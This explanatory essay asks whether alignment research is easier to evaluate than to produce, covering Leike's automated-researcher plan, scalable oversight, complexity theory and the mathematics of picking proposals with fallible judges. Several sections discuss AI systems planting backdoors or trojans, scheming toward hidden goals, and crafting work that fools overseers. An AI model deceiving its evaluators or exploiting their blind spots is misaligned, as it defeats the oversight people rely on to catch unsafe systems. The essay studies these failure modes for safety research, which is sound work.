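# Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to produce, and why do researchers disagree about which approaches are promising?

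## The claim and the plans that depend on it

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. It includes training chatbots to follow instructions, testing models for deception, studying what goes on inside a neural network, and mathematical work on training methods that nobody has built yet. The field is young. In *The Evolution of AI Alignment Research Over a Decade* (2026), Jan Leike recalls that maybe a dozen people were working on the problem when he started more than ten years ago, as a sideline, and that everyone was rather confused about how to approach it.

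Leike now leads the alignment team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he has spent years arguing for a plan to hand most alignment research over to AI. AI systems would think up the ideas, run the experiments and write up the findings. People, helped by other AI systems, would judge the results and decide what to use. Generation means producing a piece of work, such as a proof, an experiment or a plan. Evaluation means judging how good the work is, and verification is evaluation that settles the matter, as when a computer checks a formal proof. The plan is worthwhile only if evaluation takes less skill or effort than generation. The asymmetry is the claim that this is true for a given kind of work.

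### The plan of 2022

The usual reference for the plan is a March 2022 post on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, in which Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed what he called a minimal viable product for alignment. He thought people might not be able to solve alignment completely by themselves, so he set the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning its more capable successors. This system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet.

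Leike's argument starts from his own experience that it is much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one. He then asked what the best of 100 ideas from a future language model would look like, and the best of 1,000,000. Nearly all of them could be rubbish, as long as somebody can reliably pick out the good one. The bad ideas would then waste only computing power, and an organisation short of talented researchers, as every alignment team was, could use money to make progress.

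In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team built around this plan, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team had 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far and four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than people. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Leike told Daniel Filan (2023) that he wanted to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research. He sorted those tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as implementing and running experiments, which he expected AI to get very good at anyway. The second is questions specific to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight of AI or what to do next after finishing a paper. His team's job was to automate the second group. He also said that experts disagree a lot about the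 most promising directions. People who disagree about what to do next will presumably also disagree about which AI suggestions to accept.

Filan asked Leike where the training signal would come from when there is so little consensus on what good alignment research is. Leike took the lack of consensus as evidence that the problem is hard and the field immature. He still held that alignment research is fundamentally easier to evaluate than to do, though he added that evaluating it isn't easy. His example was a paper with a cool idea, some experiments and good results, which is much easier to recognise as good than to write.

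### Why training on judgements needs the asymmetry

Human judgement is used to train systems as well as to pick the best idea from a set. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people compare samples of a system's output and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the first system towards whatever outputs the reward model scores highly. Leike (2022) reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, in this way with roughly 50,000 human comparisons and 300,000 training episodes.

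In RLHF, the only measure of the work's quality is people's judgment of it. Leike told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that RLHF trains a system to avoid the kind of mistakes that people would find. The hope is that the system learns to avoid mistakes in general, but it may learn to avoid only the ones that people catch. This was mostly tolerable for the fairly simple tasks that ChatGPT did in 2023, but Leike did not expect RLHF to keep working on tasks that its judges can't follow.

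His remedy was to give the judges AI help. Suppose one system writes a program. People are notoriously bad at finding bugs, but if a second system points out a possible bug, a person can usually confirm or dismiss it quickly. Trainers can teach the second system with ordinary RLHF, because judging one criticism is easier than judging the whole program. The person and the critic then supervise a system on a harder task together, and the trainers repeat the step. This method, called recursive reward modelling, is a form of scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided.

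At each step, the assistant's task of helping to evaluate has to be easier than the task being evaluated. If it were just as hard, supervising the assistant would be as difficult as the original problem. Leike claimed that the process could go far enough to supervise a lot of alignment research, but not that it could continue indefinitely. Filan raised the possibility that the procedure might settle on critics whose complaints merely sound good to people, who would then use those critics to train more like them. Leike agreed that this was a valid worry and wanted to measure it, for instance by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether the oversight process flags it.

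### A strong version and a weak one

Readers of the March 2022 post objected that searching for proposals that look good to people will also turn up proposals that fool them. In his replies, Leike separated two versions of the claim. The strong version is that unaided people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Precision, the share of accepted proposals that are good, matters much more here than finding every good proposal, because rejecting a good one wastes only the computing power needed to generate more. If the strong version were true, RLHF should be enough to train the automated researcher. Leike thought the strong version was unlikely to be true, though he did not rule it out for the first systems able to do useful alignment work.

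The weak version of the claim is that people with AI help are better at judging proposals than at producing them. He was generally optimistic that this level of supervision would be enough.

The strong and weak versions of the claim are easy to confuse. The strong version sets an absolute standard for evaluation, while the weak version only compares evaluation with generation, so it can be true even if researchers evaluate badly. Suppose that researchers with good AI tools write a sound proposal one time in a thousand, and that half of the proposals they accept are unsound. Evaluation is still far easier than generation for them. The plan needs the share of accepted proposals that are sound to be high enough for the stakes, and the weak version alone does not ensure that.

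Leike himself gave an example of how bad work could pass evaluation. Someone who controls only the randomness during training can plant a hidden flaw, called a backdoor, in a model. An evaluator who doesn't know this trick would read the training code and miss it. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* he also wrote that people have to mistrust the system's work anyway and discard whatever they can't rigorously evaluate. That rule is sensible for evaluators who know the work is beyond them, but it doesn't help those who wrongly believe they have evaluated it properly.

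### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

How far people can trust their verdicts depends on the task. Leike distinguished "crisp" from "fuzzy" tasks in a November 2024 post, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, builds on his distinction. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ, as they do about what a research paper implies.

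A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can specify exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily, so their judgements make a good training signal. The problem is with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Adding judges helps when their errors vary, because the errors partly cancel out, but when all the judges err in the same direction, adding more leaves the error in place and probably makes the group more confident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which nineteenth-century physicists supposed that light travels. Experts widely but mistakenly agreed that it existed.

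Agreement among experts is therefore a poor stand-in for ground truth, the correct answer against which a judgement could be scored. Leike described the same problem in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. He said the tasks that concern him have a true answer, but people usually can't get at it and have to build measurable proxies for it. When the conversation with Filan turned to having alignment researchers label examples of alignment work, he asked what would happen if the researchers were wrong, given how much they disagree.

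Bowkis and colleagues think that alignment research has more of this fuzziness than work on making AI more capable. A team that wants a better coding model can train one and test it on a benchmark. But a team that wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm can't safely find out by releasing it. The team has to use proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then someone must judge how far the results apply to the powerful model. Tasks that look well defined also involve such judgments. An AI system that probes a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. In 2026 a commenter on Leike's blog pressed this point, and Leike answered that most of these small decisions arguably don't matter much. Even if he is right, someone still has to work out which ones matter.

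The terms "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" are imprecise. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares sorting tasks this way to sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader wanted a separate category for tasks that are hard to verify only because checking them takes a lot of resources, and expected AI to take over those tasks much sooner than other hard-to-verify ones.

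### Five things to judge

"Evaluating alignment research" can mean at least five different jobs, and an argument that works for one may fail for another.

A formal proof is the easiest case to evaluate, because a computer can check it line by line without relying on anyone's taste. A person still has to decide whether the theorem is relevant to real AI systems.

Other researchers can rerun an experiment's code to see whether they get the same numbers, but that won't show whether the result would hold for a larger model or one trained differently.

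Judging a proposal requires a forecast, because nobody has yet tried the method in the setting that matters. Leike's 2022 claim was about ideas at this stage. The paper in his conversation with Filan already had good experimental results, which makes it much easier to judge. Even if that example is convincing, it isn't a reason to believe the claim about untested ideas.

Evaluating a research direction means judging whether a whole line of work deserves people and money, and the outcome may take years to show. Bowkis and colleagues count this among the hard-to-supervise tasks, but Leike proposed training models on it. He told Filan that, without waiting for a project to finish, a person would say whether a suggested direction looks good and whether it is better than any they could have thought of. Training on these judgments would reward whatever impresses the person at the time.

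The overall safety assessment combines all the evidence into a judgement of how likely an AI system is to be misaligned. In the programme that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, each generation of AI agents supplies evidence about the next, while the people involved come to resemble a funding body reading the output of its grants. The assessment estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developers deploy the agent, and it joins the workforce that assesses its successor. An overconfident assessment could put a misaligned system into that workforce before anyone noticed the error.

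People can also judge the producer of the work. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" for safely automating the research at or above the level of top human experts, and he distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process behind it. People rely on the process when they trust a pocket calculator without reworking its answers by hand. To rely on it for an AI that does alignment research, they would have to know that the system is trustworthy, and learning how to establish that is a large part of the purpose of alignment research.

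### Where Leike stands in 2026

In a January post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. Claude was by then writing almost all of his team's research code, and he thought a human-level automated alignment researcher was in sight. He argued that people would be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field of expertise. But he also reported little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, after his team had focused its oversight research on them for much of 2025. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its techniques couldn't help.

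He called automated alignment research itself a hard fuzzy task, but argued that the plan could still go ahead. Several areas of alignment research have numerical measures of progress. In others, researchers could write a marking scheme and refine it until it was hard to game. If research taste, the skill of telling which questions and proposals are worth pursuing, turned out to be the bottleneck, people could let the models try many things, filter the findings and have the models replicate the most interesting ones. Besides, decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's research time.

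That last point is weaker than it looks, because a decision made in an afternoon can determine what a team works on for a year. Filtering the findings afterwards is itself evaluation, so it can replace research taste only where evaluating research is already easier than producing it.

In April Anthropic published a trial of the idea, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Copies of Claude worked on a problem that the company's researchers chose because it has a single, objective score, which most alignment problems lack. Leike (2026) wrote on X the same day that "most alignment research is not very crisp and requires research taste when evaluating". He said this was why his team had set the automated researchers to work on scalable oversight, since progress there would let them work on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision.

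The remark is consistent with what he wrote in 2022, since the taste to recognise a good idea may still be more common than the ability to have one. But if evaluation takes research taste, the judges have to be experienced alignment researchers, and the plan was supposed to get around the shortage of such people. Anthropic similarly expected evaluation to replace generation as the core bottleneck.

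The company's next trial also used only problems with measurable results. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), from August, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, therefore set Claude to work on ten failures that public benchmarks can score, including deception and sycophancy. The larger hope persists. According to Dwarkesh Patel's November summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who invented RLHF and heads the Alignment Research Center, thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence and hopes that AI systems will find the solution themselves.

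## When checking is easier than solving

Leike's case for the asymmetry begins with computer science, where the idea has a precise form. Take a small puzzle. The letters A, B and C each stand for a statement that is either true or false, and the solver has to choose values that meet four conditions:

- A or B
- not-A or C
- not-B or not-C
- not-A or B or not-C

There are eight possible choices, and only A false, B true, C false works. Finding it takes some trial and error, but anyone who has the answer can confirm it by reading through the conditions once. Each extra letter doubles the number of choices, so a puzzle with 100 letters has about 10³⁰, but checking a proposed answer still takes a single pass through the conditions.

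Computer scientists call this a satisfiability problem, or SAT. It belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In SAT, the question is whether any choice of values meets all the conditions, and a choice that does is the proof. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. Formally, a problem is in NP if there is a quick checking procedure V such that the answer for an instance x is "yes" exactly when V(x, w) accepts for some short string w. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly without being given w. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a computer that can find the answer quickly doesn't need the proof. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

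In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the larger example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which takes a computer a moment. But nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every group of 300. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, in that a quick method for any of them would give a quick method for all.

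The definition of NP guarantees short, checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. Someone who has found a working choice can show it, but someone who believes that no choice works may have no short proof. Code review has the same asymmetry, since one input can demonstrate a bug, but a claim that the code has no bugs covers every input.

### What P ≠ NP would establish

Most computer scientists believe, without proof, that P ≠ NP, and Leike takes P ≠ NP to imply that evaluation is easier than generation for a large class of problems. In November 2026, after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved a related conjecture in algebra, Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96% (*I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published some older notes on the question in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). One of his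 reasons for believing P ≠ NP was that many people had looked for a quick method for SAT and failed. He had given the same reason for believing two other conjectures about the difficulty of problems, and both were disproved in 2026. He was more persuaded by the fact that a quick method for SAT would make every problem in NP quick to solve, an argument with no counterpart for the two disproved conjectures.

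A proof of P ≠ NP would show that some problems with quickly checkable answers have no method that solves every instance quickly. Fortnow points out that software could still work fine on the instances people care about, and that even if P = NP, the solving method could be too slow for anyone to use.

Results from October 2026 show how far the theory can be from practice. OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed for 3-SAT (SAT with three letters in each condition) must grow exponentially with the number of letters. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the new method's running time grows more slowly than any exponential. But Stefan Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 letters and conditions. No computer could store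 an input that large.

The gap between checking and solving can also close in practice without progress in the theory. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Fortnow observes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that AI systems now find proofs of important theorems even though P versus NP is still open, and that he hadn't imagined this happening within five years. So a research manager can learn very little from P ≠ NP about how much easier it will be for a particular judge to evaluate a piece of work than for a particular AI system to produce it.

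### The halting problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has a more basic objection to the appeal to NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than solving among those problems. It wouldn't establish a general principle, and it leaves open whether alignment research is easy to check.

His counterexample is about programs that halt, or eventually stop. It is easy to write one, such as a program that prints "hello" and stops, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no checker can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. If a checker gave the right answer for every program, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so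 no such checker can exist.

One commenter replied that a person who wants a program that halts doesn't need such a checker, because they can reject any program that is too obscure to judge and ask for another. The commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and a decision about what "tall" means, but the customer can just ask for a taller pile. Other readers pointed out that in NP the solver provides a proof along with the answer. The author of a halting program can also provide a proof, for instance by showing that the program contains no loops. Such a proof is easy to check, even though it isn't easy to decide from scratch whether a program halts.

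In a sense, checking a yes-or-no answer can never be harder than finding it, since a judge who has a method of solving the problem can run it and compare the results. But this works because a yes-or-no question has one right answer. Many research proposals may be good, so a judge who has written a sound one has learned little about whether somebody else's is sound.

A judge who rejects everything they can't confirm will reject some correct work too. With halting programs, almost nothing is lost, because programmers can write most useful programs so that they clearly halt. Nobody knows how much would be lost in alignment research. If people can't confirm any of the methods that work on very capable systems, a strict judge will reject all of them.

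Wentworth was more worried about work that seems to pass. Someone trying to fool the judge will look for a program that *appears* to halt, so the judge sees no reason to send it back. The commenter answered that somebody else could point out the mistake, which is also the job of the AI critics in Leike's plan. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on AI-assisted evaluation, Leike hopes these critics will bring within reach all alignment research that has no flaws people could confirm once shown them.

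Wentworth argued that people would seldom notice cases where they fail to recognise a flaw even after someone points it out, so the lack of known examples is very weak evidence that such cases are rare. The commenter thought researchers could still look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. They could also study fields where the truth eventually comes out, as when somebody attacks a system through a hole that the reviewers doubted. The commenter had looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and judged that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

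A few contest entries written by people are weak evidence about what a more capable AI system could hide. Another reader pointed out that confirming and fixing reported bugs one by one never shows that none are left.

### Rice's theorem and hidden flaws

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike also questioned whether judging code is still easier than writing it when the judge isn't allowed to run it. This matters in practice if the code was written by an AI system that might have planted a trojan, because running the code to test it could already do the damage. He thought rewriting the code from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw, and he cited Rice's theorem.

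Henry Gordon Rice's 1953 theorem extends the halting result to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, such as outputting the user's password at some point, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property. The proof turns a checker for the property into a checker for halting. To find out whether a program M halts, a programmer writes a new program that runs M with its output switched off and then outputs the password. The new program outputs the password exactly when M halts, so a perfect checker for this property would also solve the halting problem.

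This rules out a perfect scanner for hidden flaws. It doesn't rule out a scanner that may answer "can't tell", and it doesn't make any particular program impossible to analyse. (Strictly, the theorem concerns machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, but far too many to try.)

Much is still possible within these limits. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. The proofs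 total about 180 million lines, with some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A proof checker can process that much text, which no person could read. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

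Crashes are bad in any program, so a checker can look for them without knowing what the program is for. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs, by contrast, as conflicts with the implicit rules for how a piece of software should work, and they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A planted trojan could easily be a logic bug, in which case the program would run smoothly and pass a no-crash proof while doing something its users never wanted.

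### Signatures, hashes and encryption

Leike listed some tasks that he thinks are harder to check than to do. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given signature is genuine. Encryption scrambles a file so that only somebody with the key can read it. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a given block of encrypted data contains a dog is very hard. Similarly, a hash function quickly turns any file into a short string of characters, but working back from the string to the file is infeasible.

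During Leike's talk, an audience member brought up digital signatures, which are an opposite case. The signer produces a signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Forging a signature without the secret key is very hard.

In cryptography, checking can be easier or harder than solving, depending on who has which information. Someone who claims that a string is the hash of a dog picture can make the claim easy to check by handing over the picture, because the judge can hash it and compare the strings. Similarly, a judge who sees only the product of two large primes has no known quick way to confirm, on an ordinary computer, that it has exactly two prime factors. If the judge also gets the factors, checking takes only a multiplication and two fast primality tests.

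An honest researcher can therefore often make a reviewer's job much easier by showing their working, whereas a dishonest one will withhold it, and the reviewer may not realise anything is missing. Leike's example of the hidden backdoor is a case of this kind. Such cases are good evidence that an adversary with a secret can make evaluation very hard, but not much evidence about ordinary research, whose authors want reviewers to understand it.

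### Games, phones, employees and supplements

Leike's broader argument relies on everyday examples and very little data. He argues that any game worth watching has to let ordinary spectators see who is winning, though very few of them could play as well. That is true, but spectators get a lot of help from the rules, which settle the result. Judging a chess position in the middle of a game is hard, as Leike acknowledges, and doing it well is a large part of being a strong player. Evaluating an untested research proposal is more like judging that position than reading the final score.

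Phones are a better example for him. Buyers can compare smartphones far more easily than they could build one, even on fuzzy qualities such as how a phone feels in the hand. Wentworth replies that the properties people can check easily often leave out some that matter. He described adjusting his neck at his desk, without noticing, to see the screen. The soreness came later, and he had to work out why. Wentworth thinks that most ergonomics is like this and that AI is too. In his view, people can easily outsource the production of alignment research with the properties they know how to check, but those properties don't include everything needed to survive.

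Other readers objected that the main thing about a chair is whether you can sit on it, which is easy to check, and that people are plainly better off buying chairs and computers than making them. Both sides seem right about furniture. The buyer with the sore neck still has a chair and can replace it next week. For alignment research, it matters a great deal whether the overlooked property is a nuisance or the thing safety depends on, and whether anyone gets a second try.

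Employees are harder to judge than phones, and a company can't practically spend as long evaluating work as its staff spend doing it. Leike argues that if this quicker evaluation didn't work, promotions and firings would be more or less random, and companies that skipped performance reviews would outcompete those that did them. At most this shows that reviews carry some information, and Leike doesn't claim that companies get a perfect signal. In his talk he guessed that society evaluates work less well as it gets harder to judge, and he wondered whether anybody has a good system for telling which economic policies work.

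Leike's own example of evaluation going wrong is food supplements. They often lack the benefits on the label, contain less of the active ingredient than the seller claims, or contain contaminants. Buyers without expensive laboratory equipment can only take the pills and see how they feel, and the market fills up with poor products. The equipment would solve only part of the problem, because it can measure what is in a pill, but establishing a health benefit takes a long trial.

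These examples also come from a biased sample. As Wentworth points out, people tend to outsource work whose results they can judge, so a list of things they buy from others will mostly contain things that are easy to judge. Leike himself wrote that his examples don't imply that the principle is true for alignment research, though he thought they pointed strongly that way, and he gave more weight to peer review of machine-learning papers.

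He also had an argument that doesn't depend on consumer goods. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else, so every AI developer would have to solve it again. This is a fair point against anyone who trusts human research and distrusts evaluation. But human researchers produce proposals slowly and can argue about them for years, while automated research could produce them much faster than people can argue about them.

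### Wei's conditions for easy verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that how hard a task is to check, compared with how hard it is to do, varies by task. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

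Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He names five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what good solutions are.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes seconds.
- **Scale:** a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
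- **Low noise:** the result of the check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- **Continuous reward:** a checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions, and Wei notes that benchmarks that don't would struggle to become popular. Popular benchmarks therefore can't show how AI does on tasks that fail the conditions.

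The mathematics of 2026 fits his law well. In October OpenAI released 372 results, some with certificates in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. As Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse*, almost no human had yet understood any of the proofs. Without a certificate, checking can be very hard even for specialists. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proofs of some famous theorems in his own field, and he says that sometimes one has to trust the authors and others who have read the paper.

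With a certificate, people only have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. Gasarch notes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that Lean might otherwise verify a different theorem from the one intended. This check can be a small job. Szeider checked the formal statement of OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

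Wei also argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of tests spares people the tedious work of reading code. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its automated researchers problems that already had a score. But somebody has to know the answers to write an answer key, and nobody has one for whether a new and more capable AI system is safe.

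Two of Wei's conditions are hard to apply to alignment research. He defines objective truth as agreement, but experts can agree and be wrong, as physicists were about the aether. Researchers will find low noise the hardest condition to confirm. A benchmark for honesty could meet the other four conditions by being fast, scalable, finely graded and popular with experts, even as its scores drifted away from honesty. If Wei's law is right, AI will improve fastest at the parts of alignment research that are easy to check, and people will have to judge more and more of the rest.

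### When the asymmetry holds

Judging a piece of work is likely to be easier than producing it, and safe to rely on, under these conditions:

- The producer can hand over something that settles the claim, such as a solution, a formal proof or an input that triggers a bug. For a claim that no flaw exists, examples are not enough.
- The producer doesn't hold back information that the judge needs.
- The properties that the judge can check include the ones that matter.
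- Mistakes show up soon, and at a cost that people can bear.
- The judge can reject whatever they are unable to confirm, and enough useful work still gets through.
- Nobody is shaping the work to exploit the judge's blind spots, or else someone can point out the flaws in a form that the judge can confirm.

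## Choosing the best of many proposals with a fallible judge

Leike's plan can work even if nearly all of a million AI-written proposals are worthless, provided that somebody can reliably pick out a good one. The rarer the good proposals are, the more reliable the judge has to be, so a judge who would be excellent at most jobs may make far too many mistakes for this one.

### When good proposals are rare

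Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 is sound, and that the judge accepts 90% of sound proposals and 1% of unsound ones. In a million proposals, 100 are sound, and the judge accepts 90 of them. The judge also accepts 9,999 of the 999,900 unsound ones, so only 90 of the 10,089 accepted proposals are sound, a precision of 0.9%. If the judge accepted only one unsound proposal in a million, the accepted proposals would include about one unsound one and 90 sound ones, and precision would be about 99%.

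In general, if a share p of the proposals is sound, and the judge accepts a sound proposal with probability t and an unsound one with probability f, then

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The judge's acceptance multiplies a proposal's odds of being sound by t/f. In the first case, the odds start at 1 to 9,999, and multiplying them by 90 gives 1 to 111. To reach even odds, the judge could accept no more than about one in 11,000 unsound proposals.

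Generating more proposals doesn't make an accepted proposal more likely to be sound. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives an exact formula for a system that makes n attempts and submits one of the accepted ones at random. The chance that the submission is correct is the precision multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share of all attempts that the judge accepts. The second factor is the chance that the judge accepts at least one attempt. In the example, it reaches 99% after about 450 proposals. From then on, the organisation almost certainly has a proposal to use, but however many more it generates, the one it uses will almost certainly be unsound.

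A better generator helps. If one proposal in ten is sound, 91% of the proposals accepted by the same judge, with the same 1% rate of false acceptances, are sound. Selection is therefore safest when good proposals are common, and in that case there is no need to generate a million of them.

Another remedy is to require several judges to agree. If three judges each accept 1% of unsound proposals and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept only one unsound proposal in a million, and precision rises to almost 99%. But if one unsound proposal in a thousand has a flaw that none of the judges can see, precision falls to about 7%, and adding a fourth judge with the same blind spot wouldn't raise it. Shared blind spots are common among AI judges, at least in mathematics. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fooled at least six of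 eight language models acting as judges.

A majority vote among judges can even lower precision. This happens when the vote increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones, which may occur if most judges accept the same wrong answers. In Iyengar's data, AI judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

### Why precision matters more than recall

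Recall is the share of sound proposals that the judge accepts. As Leike noted, computing power can make up for low recall, because a judge with half the recall needs twice as many proposals. But more computing power can't correct a false acceptance, because nobody knows a mistake was made. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same argument about AI-written programs checked by automated tests. They acknowledge that a checker might reject every correct solution, but are unsure whether this happens in practice.

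Still, being stricter raises a judge's precision only if it cuts false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A judge who accepts only 1% of sound proposals and one in a million unsound ones would accept about one sound and one unsound proposal from the million in the example, for a precision of 50%.

Low recall also increases the amount of reading. Leike counted the computing power spent on bad ideas, but somebody also has to read them. If one proposal in 10,000 is sound and a careful reading takes ten hours, finding a sound one takes about 100,000 hours, or 50 working years, even with perfect recall. AI judges would have to do most of that reading, so their false acceptance rate matters as much as that of the people who read the remaining proposals.

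### The best of a hundred and the best of a million

A judge who scores proposals can pick the one with the highest score. To see how much this helps, suppose that the quality of proposals is normally distributed, and measure it in standard deviations from the average. Suppose also that the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality.

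With these assumptions, a proposal whose score is z standard deviations above the average score has an expected quality of ρz. The highest of n scores is on average m(n) standard deviations above the average, where m(n) is the expected maximum of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected quality of the winner is therefore

gain = ρ × m(n).

| Number of proposals | m(n) | Gain if ρ = 0.5 | Gain if ρ = 0.9 |
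|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 3.47 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |

This partly supports Leike. At ρ = 0.5 the judge is poor, since its errors have three times the variance of the proposals' quality, yet selection still helps, and adding proposals always increases the expected gain. But m(n) grows only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of n. Going from 100 proposals to a million takes 10,000 times the work and doesn't quite double the gain. A perfect judge with 100 proposals does slightly better than the poor judge with a million.

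Whether a gain of 2.4 standard deviations is enough depends on how good a proposal must be to be sound. If only the best proposal in 10,000 is sound, the threshold is about 3.7 standard deviations above average. The judge's top pick out of a million then has about a 7% chance of being sound if ρ = 0.5 and about 91% if ρ = 0.9.

The winner will also look much better than it is. At ρ = 0.5, its score is typically 9.7 standard deviations of quality above average, but only a quarter of that lead reflects higher quality. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that, in general, the winner's expected quality above average is its score's lead multiplied by the share of the score's variance that comes from quality rather than error.

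### When one large error decides the winner

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being normally distributed. Very large errors are then so rare that a proposal needs both high quality and an error in its favour to win. But a reviewer of research might be slightly wrong about most proposals and wildly wrong about a few, for instance when a subtle fallacy makes a worthless idea look like a complete solution.

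Suppose the chance that the judge overrates a proposal by more than x standard deviations of quality is about 1/x². Among a million proposals, the largest error will then typically be around 1,000 standard deviations, and the second largest will be hundreds smaller. A quality difference of two or three standard deviations almost never changes which proposal wins, so the winner is almost always the one the judge overrated most. With only a handful of proposals, the errors are smaller and quality still affects the choice. The winner's expected quality therefore rises at first as the number of proposals grows, then falls back towards the average.

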